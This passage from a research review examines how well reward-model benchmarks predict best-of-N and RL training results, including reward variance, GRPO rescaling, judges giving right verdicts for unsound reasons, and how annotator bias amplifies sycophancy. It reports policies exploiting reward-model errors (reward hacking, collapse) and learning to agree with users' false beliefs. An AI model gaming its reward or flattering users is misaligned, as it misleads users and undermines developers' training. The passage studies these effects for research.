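The conditions favoured a close relationship, however. The team first tried stronger language models as generators, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that choosing between them revealed little about the reward models. They therefore used a weaker generator. This makes sense for measuring reward models, but a developer who applies best-of-N to a strong model on easy tasks should expect a looser relationship.

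The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of scores. A developer is more likely to choose among a few of the best, and a narrower range lowers the correlation. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 among reward models whose benchmark scores are spread half as widely as the full set, and to 0.40 among those spread a quarter as widely. The correlation falls because the differences between the reward models are smaller while the influences that the benchmark misses are as large as before, not because the benchmark has become less accurate.

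Of the benchmark's domains, factuality had the highest correlation with downstream results. Maths scores were especially good predictors of how well a reward model would select answers to maths and coding tasks. Focus and ties scores predicted downstream results less well, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of downstream tasks that need those skills.

Older benchmarks have done worse in this kind of test. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built *RMB*, a benchmark of real users' prompts in 49 scenarios, and compared its rankings of reward models, and those of the original RewardBench, with best-of-5 results on three outside tests of general ability, helpfulness and safety. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, while RewardBench's correlated poorly. But they tested only reward models that output a plain score, and their leaderboard lists eight of these. With eight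 models, a Spearman correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

### Training runs that level off

For RL, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 of their own reward models, using a β of 0.05. They tested the trained policies on nine sets of tasks, where the starting model averaged 54.1. The next table groups the runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average over different tasks, so scores should only be compared within a column.

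| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, but trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

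In the first group, reward models whose benchmark scores differed by 19 points produced policies that performed almost the same. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses in best-of-16, but two of the policies trained with them gained less than two points and the third gained 2.3. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to limit the gains. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a lower β.

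Correlations calculated from these 17 runs vary wildly with the choice of reward models:

| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except those trained on flipped labels | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the first group | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The benchmark identifies terrible reward models, such as the one that scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's result to 38.0. Among decent reward models, whether the reward model suited the policy mattered more than its score. Including the three deliberately bad reward models therefore makes the benchmark seem to predict PPO results better than it does. Leaving them out makes a high score look like a bad sign, but the −0.26 in the last row means very little because the nine policies differ by only 1.2 points.

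Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with the original RewardBench and three other sets of test pairs, so the problem isn't specific to their benchmark. They advise developers who use RL to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. They reported the best checkpoint of each policy over a range of training settings. This is a fair way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it hides any decline late in training and may have made the policies look more alike than they would in ordinary use.

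All of these outcomes come from automatic tests or other models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a random rank became the rejected one. They trained a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's dataset with DPO, and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

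The copies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of about 10 points either way. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so the best copy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The original Llama model was rated 1178, and four of the nine copies scored slightly below it. Bigger reward models weren't reliably better. InternLM2-20B distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones more accurately than the 7-billion-parameter version did (63% against 60%). But the copy trained with the larger model was rated 1173, and the copy trained with the smaller one was rated 1204.

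Frick and colleagues then checked which benchmark measurements would have predicted these ratings. The best predictor was plain pairwise accuracy on 16,038 human votes from the same website, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the scores again covered a narrow range, and the negative correlation doesn't show that a low score would have been better.

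The correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers compared a dozen metrics in a dozen domains, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. The same regression to the mean affects best-of-N.

### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

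When answers are either right or wrong, pairwise accuracy and the share of correct answers together determine the best-of-2 result, by the same calculation as for the two equally good groups. With more draws, the result also depends on the upper tail of the reward model's scores, so pairwise accuracy predicts it less closely. But pairwise accuracy and best-of-N both still depend on how the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses.

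RL adds several influences that no fixed set of pairs can capture. The policy's responses change during training. The outcome also depends on the size of the score differences, and therefore on *reward variance*, the spread of scores for one prompt. The learning rate, β and chance also affect the outcome. What the policy learns on one prompt changes its answers to others, whereas best-of-N treats each prompt separately.

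Experiments by Wen and colleagues support this last point. They split RewardBench by category and checked whether accuracy in one category predicted success in the same category. For best-of-N, it usually did. Success on maths had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths, and between 0.24 and 0.34 with accuracy in the other categories. Under PPO, the correlation for maths fell to 0.15, and accuracy on safety predicted success on maths better than accuracy on maths did.

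If distance from the reference model is part of the problem, a KL penalty should make PPO more predictable. Wen and colleagues tried four values:

| KL penalty | Spearman correlation | Average reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Up to a point, the penalty made accuracy a better guide to the overall order of the policies, but the most accurate proxy was then less likely to produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits the gains a good reward model could deliver, so chance has more influence on which policy comes first. Something similar may have happened in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, which used a penalty of 0.05. All the suitable reward models there led to nearly the same result.

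Comparing the first row of the table with the main experiment's Spearman correlation of 0.61 also gives an idea of how precise such figures are, since both use the same ten reward models and zero penalty. A difference of 0.1 between two correlations in this literature therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, falls between the two methods. Training changes the model's weights, but all the responses come from the original model, and the reward model mainly picks the best of 16. Their 0.77 may therefore be better evidence about selection than about RL in which the policy keeps producing new responses. They note that PPO may lead to more over-optimisation and may require different qualities in a reward model.

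### Which comparisons predict best

Wen and colleagues found that test sets made of the reference model's own responses had no consistent advantage in predicting the outcomes of selection and training, even though both score those responses or ones derived from them. They compared test sets that each used one model's responses with RewardBench's original responses, which come from many models.

| Source of the test responses | Spearman correlation, best-of-N | Spearman correlation, PPO |
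|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, the model they optimised | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The figures for single models varied by about 0.04 when the researchers drew new responses, so most of the differences are within the noise. All ten reward models also started from the same Llama model as the policy, so the experiment couldn't detect the kind of mismatch between reward model and policy that caused the Llama-based reward models to fail in the RewardBench 2 runs.

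When a benchmark mixes responses from several models, a reward model's preference for one model's style can also raise or lower its score. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked the outputs of eight language models on 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built from or its close relatives. Zhou and colleagues avoided mixing the outputs of large models in their tests because reward models tended to favour one of those models. Such a preference has little opportunity to affect best-of-N selection, because a single model writes all the candidates.

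The quality of the compared responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by gold score and formed test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the success of best-of-N when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, and the success of PPO when they compared a very good response with a middling one. The researchers attribute this to PPO moving the policy further, into a region where the order of good responses matters more.

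That explanation is plausible for PPO but less so for best-of-N, since picking one response from 1,280 is already strong selection, with a KL divergence of about 6 nats. Another reason may be that the most harmful error is giving a poor response a top score, and comparing poor responses with middling ones might show which reward models tend to do this.

Another way to improve a test set is to collect more responses per prompt. Using five responses instead of two, and measuring accuracy over all ten pairs, raised its correlation with best-of-N success from 0.64 to 0.66 and with PPO success from 0.64 to 0.67. More elaborate measures of rank agreement did at most slightly better. The correlations also varied about half as much from one test set to the next, which may be the more practical benefit. When the total number of responses was fixed, adding responses per prompt generally helped more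 than adding prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, the advantage was small for best-of-N, and there was no clear difference for PPO.

*Calibration error* compares the confidence implied by a reward model's score differences with how often the model is right. For example, among pairs whose score differences imply 73% confidence, the model should rank 73% correctly. Calibration error was a poor predictor of success, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 in best-of-N and 0.06 in PPO.

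Frick and colleagues also found a surprisingly weak link between a benchmark measure and training results. Each of their 16,038 human votes compares answers from two of 20 chat models, so they could check how well a reward model's ranking of the 20 models matched the human ranking. This agreement had almost no relationship with the ratings of the trained policies. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes the very errors that cause problems in training. A reward model may correctly rank one chat model above another overall and still be bad at picking the best of 16 answers from a single chat model.

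They also tried judging each reward model by its weakest categories of prompts rather than by its average, which raised the correlation for accuracy from 0.77 to 0.80. With nine reward models, a rise of 0.03 proves nothing, but nearly every other metric improved in the same way. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area during training. An average can also hide a conflict between goals. Among the top ten reward models on RMB, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so no single figure could predict both.

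The format of the test also seems to matter, but the results conflict. In Zhou and colleagues' best-of-5 experiments, testing whether the reward model ranked the best response above several others generally predicted success better than a pairwise test did. In the DPO experiment, pairwise accuracy predicted human ratings better than best-of-32 results on checkable tasks did. Frick and colleagues think the best-of-32 results may be more informative for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

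### Benchmarks that resemble the task

A benchmark usually predicts better when its contents resemble the intended use. Some of this reflects real ability, because a reward model that judges maths well should select good maths answers. But a correlation can also be high because the benchmark and the outcome share prompts, judges or criteria, in which case it may not hold for other uses.

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and success on the same prompts. As they replaced more of the test prompts with reworded versions, the correlation between the two held up fairly well for best-of-N but kept falling for PPO. Frick and colleagues took both the test votes and most of their training prompts from Chatbot Arena, where visitors also rated the trained models. It is therefore unsurprising that accuracy on those votes predicted the ratings better than other measures did.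 When they adjusted the ratings for answer style, this correlation fell slightly, while the weaker correlations for checkable tasks stayed the same.

This objection applies less to RewardBench 2, because Malik and colleagues checked that none of its prompts overlapped with those in twenty common evaluations. The 0.87 correlation between its scores and best-of-16 results therefore doesn't come from shared prompts.

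The clearest sign that content matters comes from CARB, a benchmark of cultural knowledge that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. CARB covers ten cultures, each in its own language. Its 8,576 items test everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms, and each item has one good response and three worse ones. The paper compares CARB with M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench that tests general skills in many languages.

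They used 20 reward models for best-of-16 and 17 for RL, and measured the results on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge. In best-of-16, CARB's ranking of the reward models correlated strongly with the results, while M-RewardBench's correlated only weakly. Like those of Malik and colleagues, the RL runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT with a β of 0.05, but they used GRPO instead of PPO. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results, a correlation of at least 0.77. M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%, a correlation of at most 0.32, which was not statistically significant.

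So benchmark scores can predict RL results, at least for some sets of reward models. It isn't clear why the relationship was so much stronger here than in the RewardBench 2 runs. One reason may be the closer match between benchmark and task. Another could be a different mix of reward models, given how much three bad ones changed the earlier correlation.

CARB and two of its three outcome tests also rely on GPT-4o, which wrote or translated many of the benchmark's prompts, helped check its labels, and graded the policies' open-ended answers. A reward model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's could do well on both the benchmark and those two tests without being more accurate about any culture. This can't explain the whole result, because CARB also predicted success on the third test, which has checkable answers.

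*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 items has two competent answers to a user's question, one written to meet that user's personal criteria and one written to avoid them. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Ma and colleagues report that scores on this benchmark correlate better with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier benchmarks do. However, they also graded the best-of-N and PPO outputs by the users' personal criteria, so this benchmark defines quality the same way the outcome measure does, while the earlier benchmarks do not.

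In the main tests, the reward models did not receive the user's profile, so they could beat chance only because personal criteria partly overlap with what most people like. Across subject areas, human raters scored the chosen answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for general helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. A reward model could therefore get many of the pairs right by recognising the generally better answer.

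## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model ordering every pair correctly is always the best possible selector for best-of-N. RL has no such guarantee, because it also uses the size of the score differences.

### Equal rankings with different spreads

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with one of four responses. A is the best, then B, then C, and D is nonsense that almost never appears. Three invented reward models score them:

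| Response | Share of outputs | Wide | Narrow | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| C | 50% | 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| D | almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Wide and Narrow rank all six pairs correctly. Flawed misranks B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. All three use the same range of scores, but nearly all of Narrow's range separates D from the rest, which is useless for a policy that almost never produces D.

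Reward variance measures this difference. For a given prompt and policy, it is the average of (score − average score)² over the policy's responses. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. Reward variance is 0.15 for Wide, 0.12 for Flawed and 0.00006 for Narrow.

| Share of A in the output | Wide | Narrow | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
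| Ideal RL policy at β = 0.1 | 99% | 23% | 98% |

Best-of-4 returns A whenever A is among the four draws, whichever reward model scores them. In RL, Wide's half-point gap between A and B multiplies the odds of A against B by 148, while Narrow's gap of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.1. Flawed therefore trains a much better policy than Narrow, despite being less accurate.

A developer could fix the problem for this prompt by dividing β by 50. But the same β usually applies to every prompt, and a reward model's scores may vary a lot on some prompts and little on others.

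### Why a small spread slows training

Training would eventually reach the ideal policy, but many runs stop long before that, so Razin and colleagues study how quickly quality rises. They analyse *policy gradient* methods, such as PPO and GRPO, which repeatedly adjust the model's weights in the direction that raises the average score fastest.

In the simplest case, each response y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability π(y) is proportional to exp(logit). With very small steps and no KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate

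π(y) × (s(y) − average score)

The average score then rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squares of these terms. Since π(y) is at most 1, that sum can't exceed the average of (s(y) − average score)², which is the reward variance. If all the likely responses score nearly the same, no small change to the policy affects the average score much, so training raises it slowly. In the example, Narrow's gaps between A, B and C are 50 times smaller than Wide's, so the policy follows the same path as it does under Wide but takes 50 times as long.

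For language models, which use the same weights for every response, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. To rule out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration, the proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink with the variance. The theorem assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. It also gives only a minimum time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

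A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can make it fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and ranks the rest in reverse order of quality, with scores near 0. With 100 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 2%, yet the policy soon learns to give the good response if it already does so occasionally. The theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful, because at almost every level of accuracy some reward models make training fast and others make it slow.

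The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and one reward model gives a high score only to A while another gives a high score only to B. A policy that often gives A and almost never B will learn quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives B and almost never A. A benchmark that ranks reward models without taking the policy into account can't be right for both policies.

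### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on different proportions of on-policy response pairs, with the remaining pairs drawn from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. Its accuracy was 100% because the division didn't change the order of the responses to any prompt.

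They then rescaled each model's rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, rather than differences between prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
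| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model could even give better results than training with ArmoRM, the model that defined true quality.

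This advantage didn't last as training continued. True quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback pairs but not on the policy's own responses were especially prone to this. Policies trained with the more accurate reward models usually also reached a given quality with less KL divergence.

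Razin and colleagues measured how well different properties of the six reward models predicted the gains after one epoch, and repeated the experiment in four other settings. The table gives Pearson correlations. The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pair.

| Setting | Variance and score gain | Variance and true gain | UltraFeedback accuracy and true gain | Variance plus accuracy and true gain |
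|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

The main result is the correlation of 0.83 in the first row, but with six reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The correlation was also much weaker in the repeats. Variance predicted the rise in the score far better than the rise in quality. This makes sense because variance limits how fast the score can rise, while accuracy affects how much of that rise reflects better quality.

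Comparing the six reward models also doesn't separate the effects of variance and on-policy accuracy very well. Among the five trained models, the two properties are almost perfectly correlated (above 0.99 in the Pythia-2.8B experiment). The evidence that variance matters separately comes mostly from the sixth model, which was built to have unusually low variance. Its results show that low variance can hold back a real training run, but not how often an ordinary reward model has variance low enough to do so.

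Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models. These are the results for Pythia-1B, including runs with GRPO:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | True gain, RLOO | True gain, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.41 | 70.0% | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.53 | 70.0% | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.54 | 70.5% | 0.173 | 0.101 |
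| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.55 | 63.9% | 0.108 | 0.080 |

Here the reward model with the lowest variance gave the best policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and its own score rose the most, but it was the least accurate, and little of the gain was real. Under RLOO, other reward models came first with two Llama-3.2-1B policies, RM-Tulu-V2-8B for one and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the other. This supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, though some of the margins were very small.

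Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but it didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues suggest that when the variance of the scores is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling them up amplifies the noise too. A single multiplier also can't correct a reward model whose scores are flat on half the prompts but not on the others.

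### Does GRPO solve the problem?

GRPO rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It draws a group of responses and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets out, gives each one the advantage

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

If a group contains A, B and C once each, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 under both Wide and Narrow, so GRPO removes the difference between them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, only the sign of the score difference affects the advantages. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt. If their GRPO runs used the standard rescaling, the size of the score differences had no effect on the advantages, and the last column of the table above provides little evidence about reward variance.

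Rescaling can't recover information that the scores don't contain. If every response in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the scores are nearly the same, rescaling turns small errors into large advantages. Under Narrow, an error of 0.03 in C's favour is enough to put C above A, and GRPO would then reinforce C as strongly as if it were clearly the best. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If one prompt has a hundredth of another's variance, its minimum squared error is a hundred times as large.

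The problem may grow during training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that reward models often give almost identical scores within a group in the later stages of RL, when responses have become more alike. Their method updates the reward model during training, with an extra loss term meant to widen the score differences within each group. With RLOO, it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. It also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so the improvement may have little to do with the spread of the scores.

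*ReDit* (2025) cites the theory of Razin and colleagues as a reason to add random noise to pass/fail rewards, and reports faster learning. The theory doesn't predict this, because noise that is independent of the response raises the measured reward variance but leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, unless a step such as GRPO's rescaling changes it. If the method works, the benefit probably comes from something else.

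Evidence on the rescaling is mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) proves that it speeds up learning under certain conditions and traces the benefit to differences in reward spread between prompts. In maths training, it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which trained a 1-billion-parameter model for only 80 steps, a variant without the rescaling or an adjustment for length solved 52.9% and 54.4% of problems in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. Both studies used checkable answers, so neither tests what happens when a learned reward model's small score differences are mostly error.

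### Likely but mediocre responses

Some ranking errors speed up training even when the overall spread stays the same. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by Razin and several of the same colleagues, explains this with the same logit formula. Under that formula, the logit of a common, mediocre response can grow faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

For example, suppose an excellent response has a score of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.8. The excellent response's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018, and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, about nine times as fast. The mediocre response soon has most of the probability. The average score is then close to 0.8, so the excellent response has only a small advantage, and it is even rarer than before. The paper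 proves that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, its accuracy falls, but the policy moves directly towards the excellent response.

The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to meet two requirements in each response. One reward gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. The half-point reward distinguishes more levels of quality, but when one requirement was much easier for the initial model, the policy trained with it sometimes learned only that requirement. In those cases, the policy could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases only the half-point reward worked, and a policy can't learn from the all-or-nothing reward if it never meets both requirements.

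The same theory suggests that many errors are harmless. If a response scores below the policy's current average, it will generally lose probability anyway, so its exact position matters little. The researchers tested a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize a misranking when all the rejected responses score below that average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this version usually predicted the results of RL better than ordinary accuracy did. Still, the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings, so most of what makes a reward model good for RL remains unexplained.

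### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, describe a failure that has nothing to do with slow learning. They study *generative* reward models, which are language models that compare two responses in writing and then name a winner. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
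|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with PPO twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The policy earned +1 if the reward model preferred its response to a fixed response from another model, and −1 if it didn't or if the policy's response was much too long. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

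Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to *spurious correctness*, meaning correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has a bulleted list. The verdict counts as correct in a benchmark, but in RL the policy can learn to add lists without becoming any kinder.

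To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro first wrote a reference explanation for each pair, based on the correct label or on human reviewers' comments. It then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive factors. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts that failed this check. On 53 examples, Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against human ones. But an explanation can fail the check because it gives a valid reason that Gemini left out, and a model's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

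Lai and colleagues tested this more directly by training new judges from two Qwen3 models. They rewarded some judges for correct verdicts alone and others only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. They then trained Qwen3-8B against each judge.

| Judge | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 82.7% | 24.6% | 58.1 |
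| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 89.2% | 25.9% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 21.7% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 87.9% | 20.1% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 88.1% | 29.0% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 14.6% | 61.7 |

Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, yet the resulting policy was half a point worse, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison between the two retrained 8B judges is more informative, because their accuracy was nearly equal and the one trained on reasons produced a policy 2.1 points better. Most of that gain came from a maths test and two chat benchmarks graded by language models, WildBench and Arena-Hard. The policy did worse on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following.

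Lai and colleagues also report that the share of verdicts with both the right label and sound reasons predicted the policies' results much better than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 across the three benchmarks, against 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. This gap depends heavily on RRM-32B, the one judge whose policy collapsed. Among the six judges in the table above, accuracy has correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 with the policies' averages, and the stricter measure has 0.81 to 0.92. The stricter measure still predicts better, but accuracy looks nearly useless only when RRM-32B is included.

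## How does a slight preference in the labels become a habit of the model?

Suppose that 55% of the time, annotators choose a response that agrees with a user's false belief over an otherwise equally good response that corrects it. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry reward model then gives agreement an advantage of 0.2 points. Say the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 raises the share of agreeing responses to about 26%, and the ideal RL policy at β = 0.1 raises it to 65%.

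In this example, the bias starts with the annotators. A trait can also spread because the reward model learns a broader rule than the labels support, or because responses with the trait are better on average. The outputs may look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

### From labels to a reward gap

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined real preference data to see whether people favoured responses that agreed with the user. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to predict which one people had chosen. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a response more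 likely to be chosen.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the labels' preference for validating responses is small and uneven. It examined three preference datasets with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

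*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, defines the tilt for a single prompt. In a *mixed pair*, one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If annotators choose the agreeing response with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are log(P/(1 − P)). The tilt is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, with both responses drawn from the reference model.

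In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two scores. Averaging over mixed pairs gives

tilt = average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting responses

The right-hand side is the reward gap, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, a tilt in the labels becomes a reward gap of the same size. The covariance identity for weak optimisation pressure then implies that a positive gap makes agreement more common.

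Agreeing responses can win most mixed pairs and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the harmless ones and −4.6 for the dangerous ones, so the tilt is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how close the win rate is to 100%.

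However, a negative gap does little to stop RL from making agreement more common in this example. If all corrections have the same score, RL makes agreement rarer only when β is above about 10, and at those values training hardly changes the policy. At β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by 35%, because the dangerous responses nearly vanish while the harmless ones become more common.

The tilt and the gap can also differ if people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The paper constructs four responses for which the tilt is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. It also proves that the gap must be positive if the tilt exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the win probability of mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the tilt has to exceed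 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. Annotators would have to choose the agreeing response about 55.5% of the time in every mixed pair to produce a tilt that large.

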